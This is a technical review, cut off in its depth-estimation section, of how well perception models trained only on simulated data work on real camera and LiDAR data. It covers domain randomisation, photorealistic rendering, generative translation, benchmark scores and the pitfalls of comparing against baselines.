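# Perception models trained only in simulation: when they work on real sensors and vehicles, and what makes them fail

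## What training a perception model only in simulation means

A perception model is the part of an automated vehicle or robot that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular driving system in which perception finds objects and road structures, localisation estimates where the vehicle is, planning picks a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering and braking. The sensor is usually a camera or a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever its beams hit and returns the hits as a cloud of 3D points.

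A perception model's output depends on its task. An object detector draws a box around each car or pedestrian and attaches a class name and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or vegetation, to every pixel or point, and a depth model estimates the distance to the surface shown in each pixel.

Perception models learn from examples labeled with the right answer. People usually have to label real recordings by hand, which is slow and expensive, and for some tasks nearly impossible (nobody can mark by eye how far every pixel moves between two video frames). A simulator produces the sensor data and the labels together. In simulation-only training, the model learns its task entirely from simulated data. Using the trained model on real data without further training is called zero-shot transfer. The common alternative, fine-tuning, continues the training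 on real data. The sim-to-real gap is the accuracy lost on real data compared with some reference.

### How a simulator produces labelled data

Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDriveSim*, divide the production of their synthetic driving dataset, 133,780 frames in all, into simulation, rendering and labelling.

Simulation starts with a scene. Artists can place every house and car by hand, but a set of rules that includes random choices gives more variety. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that lays out the centreline of a road, adds parallel lanes and then positions cars along each lane. The program draws details such as position and colour from probability distributions, which someone has to tune. Using very wide distributions, in the hope that reality falls within their range, is called domain randomisation. Traffic then moves through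 the scene in chosen weather and at a chosen time of day.

Next, the software computes what a sensor in that scene would record. For a camera, a graphics engine works out the colour of each pixel from the surfaces and lights. For a LiDAR, the program casts a ray for each laser pulse, finds the first surface the ray hits and records the distance to it.

Labeling the images takes almost no work once the scene exists. *Unity Perception* (Borkman, Crespi and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme for the Unity game engine in which a person tags each 3D model in the library once, for instance as "motorcycle". The software then derives the bounding boxes and pixel masks for every frame from the state of the scene and the rendered image.

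Many synthetic driving datasets come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with ready-made maps, simulated traffic and virtual sensors. Jadon and colleagues find its images artificial and short of detail, though several of these researchers worked at Parallel Domain, the company whose simulator they used instead. Researchers often use three datasets of real recordings. KITTI has camera images and 64-beam LiDAR scans from Karlsruhe, Germany. Cityscapes has camera images of European city streets with a class label for every pixel. nuScenes has camera, radar and 32-beam LiDAR recordings from Boston and Singapore.

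### Measures of accuracy

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region fits the true one. It is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. The predicted box would count as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, the usual threshold for cars in KITTI.

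Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the model finds. A developer can usually buy one with the other by moving the confidence score below which the system discards a detection. Average precision (AP) takes in the whole range of such settings for one class. Suppose a test set contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes, which in order of falling confidence are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision stands at 1.0 when the first car turns up, 1.0 at the second and 0.75 at the third, and the car that never turns up counts as 0. The average is 0.69. (Benchmarks differ a little in how they smooth the curve.)

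Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes, so APs of 0.69 for cars and 0.41 for pedestrians give an mAP of 0.55. An mAP means little without its IoU threshold. Some papers use only 0.5. Borkman and colleagues also report an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is lower for the same detector because loosely drawn boxes fail the stricter thresholds.

The usual score for segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU), which takes the IoU of each class over all the pixels of the test set and averages over the classes. A model with 0.95 on road and 0.45 on pedestrians averages 0.70 over the two, however few pixels the pedestrians fill. Missing classes therefore lower the score a lot. Cityscapes scores 19 classes, and by Jadon and colleagues' count, SHIFT, a large dataset made with CARLA, covers only 12 of them. A model trained only on SHIFT's labels cannot score above 12/19,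 or about 0.63, even if it is perfect on all 12.

### Four parts of the gap

Simulated and real data differ in appearance, content, sensor behaviour and labelling rules. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (Prabhu, Acuna and colleagues, 2023) defines the appearance and content gaps exactly. Let C be the class of an object, B its bounding box and x the image. The content gap is the difference between simulation and reality in P(C), how often each class occurs, and in P(B | C), how large the objects of a class are and where they sit in the image. The appearance gap is the difference in P(x | B, C), which means that objects of the same class, size and position have different pixels in simulated and real images.

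A rendered car with paint that is too even and shadows that are too sharp is an example of the appearance gap. Kar and colleagues illustrate the content gap with Virtual KITTI, a synthetic dataset whose makers matched the positions of objects to the real KITTI recordings. Those recordings show Karlsruhe, but a vehicle in Tokyo would meet much heavier traffic and many more high-rise buildings, a difference that better rendering can't fix. The content gap is also hard to measure, as *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) points out, because the calculation needs labels for the real data, which a team that trains only in simulation may well not have.

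The sensor gap covers what the measuring device does to the signal. *Physical AI* (2026) lists errors in camera calibration and timing, and missing depth readings on shiny or transparent surfaces. For example, a simple simulated depth camera reports the distance to a glass door, while a real one may report nothing. Under Prabhu and colleagues' definition, this would count as appearance because the scene stays the same while x changes. It deserves a separate entry because it has a different remedy, which is to measure the device, and because changing the device can also hurt a model trained on real data.

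Synthetic datasets can also follow a different labelling convention from real ones, which is easy to overlook. Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024) compared five real and two synthetic datasets in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*. In Synscapes, a set of rendered street scenes modelled on Cityscapes, the software labels objects that are almost entirely hidden or very far away, which human annotators skip. A detector trained on such labels can report objects where the image shows almost no sign of them.

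Datasets also differ in how much of an object a box covers. Annotators for *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) had to draw the smallest box around all visible parts of an object, while annotators for nuImages, a sister dataset of nuScenes, also had to estimate the hidden parts. Suppose a van hides half of a car. If the simulator boxes the whole car and the human annotator boxes only the visible half, a detector that follows the simulator's rule exactly gets an IoU of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, that counts as one false detection and one missed car, even though the detector located the car correctly. Two real datasets can disagree in the same way, so part of an apparent sim-to-real gap may come from labeling rules rather than from simulation.

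### The choice of reference

Measuring how much accuracy a model loses on real data requires a baseline. One option is the model's own score on simulated test data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines the performance gap this way for robot control, as the difference between a given policy's performance in simulation and in the real world. However, an easy simulation inflates this gap. Removing hard cases from the simulated test set widens it without changing the model's accuracy on real roads.

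Perception papers more often compare the simulation-trained model with a model of the same design trained on real data from the same dataset as the test data. Jadon and colleagues call this second model the "oracle". It is a demanding standard because its training and test data share the sensor, the annotators' rules and often the region, which gives it an advantage in all four parts of the gap.

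A team with no recordings from the place where it will operate cannot train such an oracle. Its realistic alternative is a model trained on someone else's real data, which also loses accuracy when the place changes. *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2020) includes a parking experiment with this kind of change, using real training images from a car park in Dearborn and test images from another in Palo Alto.

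The size of the gap between simulation and reality depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical example, a simulation-trained detector reaches an AP of 0.50 on real images of a city. If it scored 0.80 on simulated images, the gap is 30 points. Compared with a model trained on real images of the same city that scores 0.70 on the same test, the gap is 20 points. Compared with a model trained on real images from another country that scores 0.48, there is no gap.

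### Where real data enters

Papers use "synthetic" broadly. Lambertenghi and colleagues count an observation as synthetic even when its appearance comes from a model trained on real measurements. This convention is reasonable, but it covers very different training sets. The scale below orders the common cases roughly by how directly the training images draw on real recordings.

| Level | What comes from reality |
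|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor specifications, such as resolution, mounting position and beam pattern |
| 2 | Statistics of unlabelled real recordings, as a target for the simulated scenes |
| 3 | Label statistics, or labelled real data for choosing settings or the final model |
| 4 | A backbone (the feature-extracting part of the network) pre-trained on real images |
| 5 | An image generator trained on real images, which produces or restyles the training images |
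| 6 | Scenes reconstructed in 3D from real recordings |
| 7 | Real images as the background of the training images |

A model can be at several levels at once. Level 7 falls outside simulation-only training as defined above, because the training set includes real recordings. Each result in the later sections is placed on this scale.

RealDriveSim is at level 1 because its virtual camera copies the resolution and calibration of the Cityscapes camera, and its two virtual LiDARs copy the scanners of KITTI and nuScenes. Meta-Sim is at level 2 or 3. Kar and colleagues train a network to adjust the attributes of simulated scenes, such as the positions of cars, until the rendered images resemble a set of real ones in their overall statistics. Where a small labelled real set exists, they also train a detector on the rendered images, test it on that set and use the score to adjust the scenes again.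 The detector is then trained only on simulated images, but real labels have influenced the content of those images.

Pre-training is so routine that it is easy to overlook. Borkman and colleagues describe one of their training runs as using only synthetic data, but the network started with a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This puts the run at level 4, even though they chose the final model by its error on held-out synthetic images. Their real-data baseline started with the same backbone, so the comparison is fair, but we can't tell from it how well training in simulation works without any photographs.

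The parking experiment in *Deflating Dataset Bias* made simulated car parks look photorealistic using a generator trained on unpaired simulated and real images (level 5). Its detector was also pre-trained on real images. *ParkGaussian* (2026) is an example of the reconstruction behind level 6. It rebuilds underground garages in 3D from a car's surround-view cameras, with an emphasis on the painted slots, so that a computer can render views the cameras never captured. A simulated copy of a particular place and its sensors is called a digital twin.

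### A parking-slot detector with real backgrounds

*Enhancing AVM-based parking-slot detection with synthetic data* (Zhang, Liu and Gao, 2026) is about finding painted parking slots in a top-down view that software stitches together from a car's fisheye cameras. Its abstract reports that models trained only on synthetic data reach a precision 1.32 points higher than models trained on real images.

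Zhang and colleagues edit real images instead of using a 3D simulator. The images come from the public PSV dataset, which has 2,550 for training and 1,274 for testing. A segmentation model finds the painted lines, and an inpainting network pre-trained on photographs erases them. The program then draws new parking slots with random shapes, textures and curvature, in colours based on real examples, and blends them into the real ground. This produces about 300,000 images. A detector trained on the labelled real images ranks the generated images by how closely its predictions match their labels, and the 24,000 best matches form the training set. On the scale, this is level 7 with a good deal of level 3.

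Three detector designs were tested on the real test images. A detection counts as correct if the distances between its two corner points and the true ones add up to no more than 10 pixels, or about 17 centimetres on the ground.

| Training images | DeepPS, precision / recall (%) | DMPR-PS, precision / recall (%) | GCN, precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.54 / 88.67 | 91.35 / 82.97 | 95.88 / 92.62 |
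| All synthetic | 42.61 / 52.63 | 47.46 / 51.74 | 49.26 / 56.37 |
| Selected synthetic | 94.86 / 66.63 | 92.02 / 67.14 | 96.42 / 66.27 |

DeepPS gains 1.32 points in precision when trained in simulation instead of on real data, but its recall falls from 88.67% to 66.63%, which the abstract omits. The simulation-trained detector misses a third of the parking slots, while the real-trained one misses about a ninth. On a second, private dataset, simulation training raises DeepPS's precision by about one point and lowers its recall by 12 points.

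Without the selection step, precision falls below 50% for all three designs, so the main result depends on a detector already trained on labelled real images. Zhang and colleagues chose the cutoff of 24,000 by comparing results for different quantities. The figures for 24,000 in that comparison are identical to the final GCN figures, which suggests that they used the test images to help choose the training set.

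In one side experiment, GCN's recall was 94.70% when the outlines of the real slots were kept and only properties such as texture and brightness varied, against 66.27% with randomly drawn outlines. The backgrounds were real in both cases. Most of the missing recall therefore seems to come from content, meaning where the slots lie and what shape they have, and copying the layout from real labels recovered it.

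## Camera experiments on detecting and segmenting road scenes

The most direct test of simulation-only training for cameras is to train a model on rendered images, run it on a public set of real road images and compare its score with that of the same network trained on real images. Researchers have run this test since about 2016, mostly on KITTI and Cityscapes. All AP, mAP and mIoU scores below run from 0 to 100.

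Early work either varied the training images drastically, with no attempt at realism, or tried to make them look like photographs. Most of the experiments comparing these two approaches date from 2016 to 2018, and they used networks that are now outdated, so their absolute scores are no longer informative. The comparisons within each paper are still useful because the same network was trained on each set of images.

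### Domain randomisation on a tabletop

The standard reference for domain randomisation is a robotics experiment that has nothing to do with roads. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate a small geometric object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single webcam image. They built a rough copy of the table and robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a simple renderer. For every training image, the program drew a new scene:

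1. It put the target object on the table at a random position, along with up to ten distractor objects.
2. It gave every surface, including the floor and the robot, a random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern.
3. It chose the number of lights, their positions and how shiny their reflections looked.
4. It moved the virtual camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around a hand-set starting point, turned it by up to 0.1 radians and changed its field of view by up to 5%.
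5. It rendered the image, added random noise and stored the object's coordinates as the label.

A network trained this way can't rely on any particular colour or shadow, because these change from one image to the next while the object's shape stays the same.

On 480 real webcam images, the networks located the objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. Tobin and colleagues did not train a network on real images for comparison. A robot using two of the best detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

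Tobin and colleagues found that, with enough simulated images, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well as one pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, and for several objects it did best. They had expected pre-training to be necessary. The runs without it are at level 1 on the scale of real-data use, which is rare among camera experiments.

They also removed parts of the recipe one at a time. Without distractors in the training images, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. With a fixed training camera, the error for an object on its own rose from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres. Accuracy dropped markedly with fewer than 1,000 texture combinations.

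In *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications*, Horváth, Erdős and colleagues (2022) got similar results with ten types of industrial parts. Their detector reached an mAP of 86.3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on 190 real images. Adding copies of a single real image to the training set raised this to 97.4, mostly because the detector got better at telling similar parts apart. They also cite Borrego and colleagues, whose Faster R-CNN detector for boxes, cylinders and spheres scored 82 after training on 9,000 simulated images and 88 after training on 121 real ones.

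A tabletop is an easy case, though, because the camera barely moves, the objects stay at about the same distance, and there are few objects to detect.

### Randomised cars on KITTI

Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, applied the method to road images. They generated 100,000 images that look nothing like a street. In each one, they placed up to 14 cars, chosen from 36 3D models, at random positions and angles in front of a random photograph. They added random geometric shapes among the cars and covered both the cars and the shapes with textures cut from other photographs.

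Tremblay and colleagues compared the randomised images with Virtual KITTI, the synthetic copy of KITTI's scenes. They trained three detectors on each set and tested them on 500 real KITTI images, counting only large, mostly visible cars and using an IoU threshold of 0.5. Two detectors scored higher when trained on the randomised images (71.5 against 64.6 for R-FCN, and 46.3 against 36.1 for SSD). Faster R-CNN, the strongest of the three, scored slightly higher when trained on Virtual KITTI (79.7 against 78.1).

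Training on such crude images worked surprisingly close to as well as training on a copy of the test scenes, but training on real images worked much better. After further training on 6,000 real KITTI images, the randomised model reached 98.5, which Tremblay and colleagues report is 2.1 points higher than with real data alone. This implies a real-only score of about 96.4 and a sim-to-real gap of about 18 points on the easiest cars at a lenient threshold.

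This result also falls outside simulation-only training as defined here. The backgrounds were real photographs (level 7) and the backbones were pretrained on ImageNet (level 4). Tremblay and colleagues also stopped training when the score on the real test set levelled off, and reported the best result (level 3). Using the test set this way probably raised the scores for both training sets, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

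### Keeping the road layout plausible

Random placement removes context that helps identify objects in road scenes. A distant car may cover only a few pixels, and people recognise it partly because it sits in a lane. A detector trained on cars floating in front of holiday photographs cannot learn to use that cue.

In *Structured Domain Randomization*, Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018) randomised scenes but made them follow the structure of a road. Their program picks one of about 20 scenarios, such as a rural two-lane road. The scenario determines the distributions for global settings, which include the road's curvature, the sun, the clouds and the camera angle. These settings in turn determine a set of parallel curves for lanes, pavements and verges. Finally, the program places objects on the matching curves, with vehicles in lanes, pedestrians on pavements and houses at the side,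 and renders the image. Prakash and colleagues write the probability of an image as p(scenario) × p(global settings | scenario) × p(curves | global settings) × p(objects | curves). Plain randomisation lacks the last dependence because it places objects without regard to the road.

The same Faster R-CNN detector was trained on several datasets and scored on KITTI car detection at the stricter threshold of 0.7. KITTI's "easy" group contains only large, visible cars, while "hard" also includes small and heavily obscured ones. Sim 200k is a set of video-game images, and BDD100K is a large set of real images from the United States.

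| Training images | Real KITTI test images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomisation, 25,000 | 7,500 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Virtual KITTI, 21,000 | 7,500 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Sim 200k, 200,000 | 7,500 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Structured randomisation, 25,000 | 7,500 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |
| Structured randomisation, 25,000 | 1,500 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 52.5 |
| Real BDD100K, 70,000 | 1,500 | 59.7 | 54.3 | 45.6 |
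| Real KITTI, 6,000 | 1,500 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

Structured randomisation more than doubles the hard score of plain randomisation. Adding images does not close the gap, because plain randomisation levels off at about 26 even with 100,000 images, while structured randomisation reaches 43.7 with 1,000.

On the hard group, the simulation-trained detector scores 7 points higher than the one trained on real BDD100K images and 36 points lower than the one trained on real KITTI images. The KITTI-trained detector's score is probably inflated, because KITTI's images come from a limited number of drives and a random split can put similar views of the same street in both the training and test sets. The BDD100K-trained detector may score lower partly because BDD100K's labelling rules differ from KITTI's. In this test, the simulator was a better choice than BDD100K for a team without local recordings.

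The easy scores deserve less trust than the others. Training on the same set gives a score of 77.3 on all the images and 69.6 on a random fifth of them. With that many cars, chance alone should not produce a gap of nearly 8 points.

The structured images are at level 4, again because the backbone was pretrained on ImageNet. The plain-randomisation images here are at level 7 because they use real photographs as backgrounds. They still do much worse than the structured images, so real pixels don't make up for the lack of a sensible scene.

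Prakash and colleagues also removed features of their simulated scenes one at a time. Replacing the 3D surroundings with random flat images lowered the score. Keeping every car in its lane also lowered it, because the detector became weaker on parked cars and cars in side streets. Their results only partly support their conclusion that variety of scenes is important, since the kind of scene seems to have mattered more. Training on rural scenes alone gave 46.0 and suburban scenes alone 47.7, but urban scenes alone gave 51.9, almost as high as the 52.5 reached with nothing removed.

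### Training images from a video game

Researchers who favoured realism had started with commercial video games, which already contain detailed cities that took hundreds of person-years to build. In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) captured images from Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V) at different times of day and in different weather. They used object positions and depth from the graphics card's memory to produce tight boxes around the cars without human labelling, and built sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 images.

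They trained Faster R-CNN on each set, starting from ImageNet weights (level 4), and tested it on 7,481 real KITTI images at a threshold of 0.7. The detectors trained on 50,000 and 200,000 game images beat one trained on real Cityscapes images at all three difficulty levels. The abstract describes this result as simulation outperforming human-annotated real data.

The Cityscapes baseline was weak. It had only 2,975 images, and its boxes came from the dataset's coarse outlines, which annotators draw quickly and loosely, so it was at a disadvantage under an overlap threshold of 0.7. The game images lost their advantage in a later test by Prakash and colleagues, which used BDD100K, a real dataset that is larger than Cityscapes and has proper boxes. On hard cars, the detector trained on 200,000 game images scored 42.1 and the one trained on BDD100K scored 45.6. The two figures come from different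 selections of KITTI images, but they are roughly comparable because the structured-randomisation detector scored almost the same on both selections.

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues concluded that a game image was less useful for training than a real one, because the real world varies more in lighting, colour and texture, and they compensated by using more images. Prakash and colleagues got better results with an eighth as many images. They attribute this to geometry, since every building and tree in the game stays in the same place.

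### Photorealistic rendering and Synscapes

Wrenninge and Unger (2018) aimed for much greater realism in *Synscapes*. They rendered 25,000 street scenes by path tracing, a film-effects technique that follows light as it bounces between surfaces. They then simulated the camera, including light scattered inside the lens, electronic noise and the curve that converts light into pixel values. The dataset is modelled on Cityscapes and includes all 19 of its classes.

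In their main training experiment, they trained the same segmentation networks on Synscapes, on GTA images and on real Cityscapes images, and tested them on the Cityscapes validation set. Jadon and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2025 with SegFormer, a newer network.

| Network | GTA | Synscapes | Real Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRRN (2018) | 20.9 | 45.2 | 68.3 |
| DeepLab v3+ (2018) | 32.2 | 50.4 | 76.6 |
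| SegFormer (2025) | 45.1 | 51.7 | not reported |

With DeepLab, Synscapes beats the game images by 18 points and real data beats Synscapes by 26. The remaining gap is very uneven. Cars score 84.0 after training on Synscapes and 94.6 after training on real images, while buses score 19.0 and 85.9, and trains 5.2 and 78.4. Together, trucks, buses and trains account for about two fifths of the whole 26-point gap, though they are only three of the 19 classes. A vehicle that mostly needs to find roads, cars and people would experience a smaller loss than the mean suggests. (People still lose 14 points and pavements 36.)

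Synscapes' 18-point lead over GTA may come from more than better rendering, since Synscapes also has a new scene in every image and a layout modelled on the test set. Jadon and colleagues' results suggest that the layout accounts for much of the lead. When they tested the same SegFormer models on BDD100K, which shows American roads, the Synscapes model's score dropped from 51.7 to 35.4. The GTA model, trained on images of a fictional American city, dropped only from 45.1 to 43.7. It therefore scored 8 points higher than the Synscapes model on American roads, even though GTA is the older and less realistic dataset.

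### Newer segmentation scores

Training on GTA and testing on Cityscapes has become a standard experiment, and scores have risen considerably. Horváth and colleagues cite an early score of 29.6 for a model that was not adapted to Cityscapes. Wrenninge and Unger's DeepLab scored 32.2, and Jadon and colleagues' SegFormer scored 45.1. The SegFormer score is a baseline rather than a record, because Jadon and colleagues deliberately left out every technique for improving transfer.

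The game has not changed over this period, so the rise comes from the networks, their training recipes and the backbones' pretraining on photographs, rather than from better simulation. With the same change of network, the gain on Synscapes was just over one point. The training settings differ between the two papers, but a better network seems to have helped most where the images were least realistic.

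Jadon and colleagues tested three other simulated datasets. On Cityscapes, their own RealDriveSim reached 47.4; SHIFT, made with the CARLA simulator, reached 35.6; and SYNTHIA, an older dataset made with the Unity game engine, reached 33.2. The SHIFT model scores zero on six classes, most of which SHIFT does not label. On the other 13, it averages 52.0 and the GTA model averages 53.5. Nearly all of the gap between SHIFT and GTA therefore comes from missing labels, so SHIFT's low score is weak evidence for their view that CARLA images look too artificial.

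They also trained Faster R-CNN detectors for eight classes and scored them at a threshold of 0.5. On Cityscapes, the detector trained on RealDriveSim reached an mAP of 48.6, compared with 44.1 for Synscapes and 14.9 for SHIFT. There is no detector trained only on real images for comparison, but fine-tuning the RealDriveSim model on Cityscapes raised its score to 64.8, so the simulation-only model was at least 16 points below what the network could achieve. On BDD100K, the same model scored 20.1, and fine-tuning on real BDD100K images raised its score only to 21.1. Something other than training in simulation must be keeping the BDD100K scores low, so they are a poor measure of transfer.

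### What the real-image backbone contributes

Almost every road experiment above started from a backbone trained on photographs, which may deserve part of the credit.

Tremblay and colleagues came closest to separating the contribution of pretraining on real photographs from the simulator's. Besides ImageNet, they tried a network trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, including cars. Without any simulated images, it scored 56.1 on their KITTI test. Further training on randomised simulated images raised the score to 83.7, a gain of nearly 28 points over training on real labelled cars alone. With the same simulated images, starting from COCO instead of ImageNet raised the score by almost 6 points, so the choice of photographs mattered too.

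They also compared ImageNet weights with random ones and found that pre-training helped significantly, even with a million simulated images. This conflicts with Tobin and colleagues' finding that random weights were nearly as good, most likely because the tasks differ. Detecting coloured blocks on a table requires little knowledge of what the world looks like, whereas a car detector has to handle paint, glass, foliage and crowded backgrounds that crude renders don't contain.

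Another option is to freeze the backbone, so that training on simulated images adjusts only the later layers. This is meant to preserve what the backbone learned from photographs. In Tremblay and colleagues' test, however, freezing lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 78.1 to 66.4 and R-FCN's from 71.5 to 69.4. They suspect that their simulated images were varied enough to improve the backbone, and that freezing prevented this.

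That result used ImageNet features from 2018 and may not hold for later backbones such as DINOv2, which Meta trained on a far larger collection of unlabelled photographs. If a model with a frozen DINOv2 backbone does well on Cityscapes after training on GTA, it has learned from simulated images which features correspond to "road" or "bicycle", but the features themselves were learned from real photographs. This is a good way to build a segmentation model, but judging the simulator requires a comparison in which only the simulated dataset changes, together with a model trained on real data using the same backbone.

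### Translating renders with a generative model

A more recent form of the realism strategy changes the simulator's output rather than the simulator itself. *NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) makes videos from CARLA look real using a video diffusion model, which generates video by gradually removing noise. The method reuses the original labels, so the new video has to keep every object in its place.

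The generator takes the simulator's G-buffers as input to keep the scene consistent. These maps, produced during rendering, record each pixel's distance, the direction the surface faces, its base colour, and how metallic and rough it is. A text prompt sets the weather and time of day.

The generator first learns to follow the maps from 1,795 clips of a different simulated city, where the maps are exact. It then learns what real streets look like from 5,819 real driving clips, for which another pre-trained model estimates the maps. Because these estimates are noisy, at this stage Lu and colleagues freeze the part of the generator that processes the maps and train only a small set of additional weights.

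The translator was trained on 5,819 real clips from the OpenDV collection of driving videos. It builds on Wan2.2, a general video generator already trained on a large body of video. It did not need labelled boxes or masks for the real clips. This puts the method at level 5.

For the perception test, Lu and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 detector and a SegFormer segmentation model on different versions of the same CARLA scenes. They tested the detector on nuImages and the segmentation model on Cityscapes, without fine-tuning on either dataset. The first detection column averages over IoU thresholds, and the second uses only the 0.5 threshold.

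| Training video | nuImages AP | nuImages AP at 0.5 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CARLA render | 16.7 | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Translated, depth map only | 14.7 | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| Translated, edges only | 17.1 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| Translated, base colour only | 18.8 | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| Translated, all five maps | 19.4 | 40.6 | 40.8 |

The scenes and labels are the same in every row, so this tests the effect of appearance more cleanly than comparing two datasets would. Full translation adds 8.4 points of mIoU and 2.7 points of AP, which shows that the appearance gap lowers accuracy. It seems to affect segmentation more than detection.

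In the depth-only row, the translated videos produce a better segmentation model than the raw renders but a worse detector. Lu and colleagues found that depth alone gives the generator too little guidance, so it makes errors in the video. If a car in the new video no longer fills its old box, the detector learns from a wrong label. Such errors do more harm to box labels than to labels for large regions such as road and sky, which can remain usable.

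Lu and colleagues give no score for a model trained on real images, so it is impossible to say what share of the gap the translation closed. It probably left most of it. The 40.8 on Cityscapes is still below the 45.1 that Jadon and colleagues got from untranslated GTA images with the same type of network, and well below their 51.7 for Synscapes. (The training settings and possibly the size of the network differ.)

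Older translation experiments had mixed results. In *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation*, researchers at Ford kept the size of the training set constant and varied the share of synthetic images. For lane detection, the real training images came from CULane and the test images from TuSimple. Training on real images alone gave an F-measure, which combines precision and recall, of 49.8%, compared with 4.0% for simulated images alone and 6.7% for translated images alone. Making one tenth of the training images real raised the score to 32.6% with simulated images and 47.0% with translated ones. The best score, 69.7%, came from a mix with 60% translated images.

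In the Ford team's parking experiment, by contrast, simulation-only training beat training on real images from a different place. A detector trained on real images from the car park in Dearborn found none of the empty slots in Palo Alto. Training only on simulated images scored 4.1%, and training only on translated images scored 21.0%. All of these results are too low to be useful in a vehicle. The team also relied on real labels, because it picked the final version by its score on the Dearborn test images.

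Some recent claims about translation have not been tested on real data. In *A Unified 3D Object Perception Framework for Real-Time Outside-In Multi-Camera Systems*, Wang, Pusegaonkar and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's Cosmos model to restyle simulated footage from fixed warehouse cameras. They write that this significantly improves zero-shot generalisation to real sites, but their main benchmark, the AI City Challenge 2025 dataset, is synthetic, so a high score on it can't show this. They also guided the model with edges alone, which improved detection by only 0.4 points of AP in Lu and colleagues' test.

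### Noise, contrast and light

A simulator can imitate both the scene and the camera's flaws. The few experiments that turn these flaws on and off suggest that sensor noise matters little, but colour may matter a lot.

Tobin and colleagues found no meaningful difference when they left out random noise. The error for a single object went from 1.3 to 1.4 centimetres, far less than the spread between images. Tremblay and colleagues got a similar result with cars. Their baseline scored 73.7, compared with 73.6 without random brightness and contrast, and 72.0 without any image augmentation, including noise, cropping and resizing. Keeping the lights fixed in the 3D scene lowered the score further, to 67.6. Changing the brightness of a finished image does not move its shadows, which may be why it can't replace varied lighting.

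The order changed with structured scenes. Prakash and colleagues found that removing random colour saturation hurt performance more than any other change, including removing the 3D surroundings. Reducing contrast from 150% of normal to 100% also hurt more than keeping the time of day constant. A plausible explanation is that plain randomisation covers cars in pieces of photographs, which already vary widely in colour, while structured randomisation uses nine standard paint colours and needs another source of colour variation. The 150% contrast setting is also quite specific, and if KITTI scores guided that choice, real labels influenced the training images (level 3).

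None of these comparisons isolates the effect of blur or exposure. Synscapes includes lens scatter and a realistic response to light, but it also uses path tracing and a new scene layout, so we cannot tell how much of its lead over GTA comes from the camera model.

### Where randomisation and realism still disagree

On road scenes, plain domain randomisation looked competitive only while the tests left out small and hidden cars. When Prakash and colleagues included them, it performed far worse than both the game images and Virtual KITTI. The assumption that synthetic data need not be realistic has therefore not held up for road scenes. According to the survey *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019), work on domain randomisation had made this assumption until structured randomisation, which was the next logical step.

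The evidence doesn't clearly favour the realism camp either, because its best dataset is also randomised. To make it, Wrenninge and Unger varied every scene parameter independently and never used the same street twice. Both sides ended up with plausible layouts and a great deal of variety, but they still disagree about how much effort to spend on the look of each surface.

Wrenninge and Unger also argue for realism from a test in the opposite direction, from real images to synthetic ones. A DeepLab model trained on real Cityscapes images scored 78.8 on Cityscapes, 63.6 on Synscapes and 45.8 on GTA. They read this as a sign, though not proof, that Synscapes images are closer to real ones for the network than GTA images are. The layout that Synscapes shares with Cityscapes could again explain the result instead.

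Tremblay and colleagues argue that unrealistic variation itself helps, because it forces the network to rely on shape. Lu and colleagues' gains are evidence against the strong form of this view, that surface appearance doesn't matter, but they don't rule out the weaker form, that random textures would work as well as realistic ones. Testing the weaker form would require training on the same CARLA scenes a third time, with the same layout and labels but random materials on every surface. If that version also reached about 40 on Cityscapes, a developer could skip the video generator and its thousands of real driving clips.

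## Benchmarks on depth, stereo, motion, object pose and human images

On road scenes, a detector or segmentation model trained in simulation usually scores well below the same network trained on local real data. But developers routinely use only synthetic labels to train models that estimate distance, and some of these models match or beat ones trained on real labels.

Two common methods estimate distance from camera images. Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance at every pixel of a single image, using cues such as perspective and the usual size of objects. Stereo matching calculates distance from the shift between the images of two cameras mounted side by side.

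### Why Depth Anything V2 dropped real labels

People can't label the distance to every point in an image by hand, so real depth labels come from instruments or algorithms, which make mistakes. *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang et al., 2024) shows that depth sensors fail on glass and stereo algorithms fail on blank or repetitive surfaces. Structure-from-motion, which reconstructs a scene from many photographs, makes errors when something in the scene moves. Real labels also tend to smear thin objects such as chair legs.

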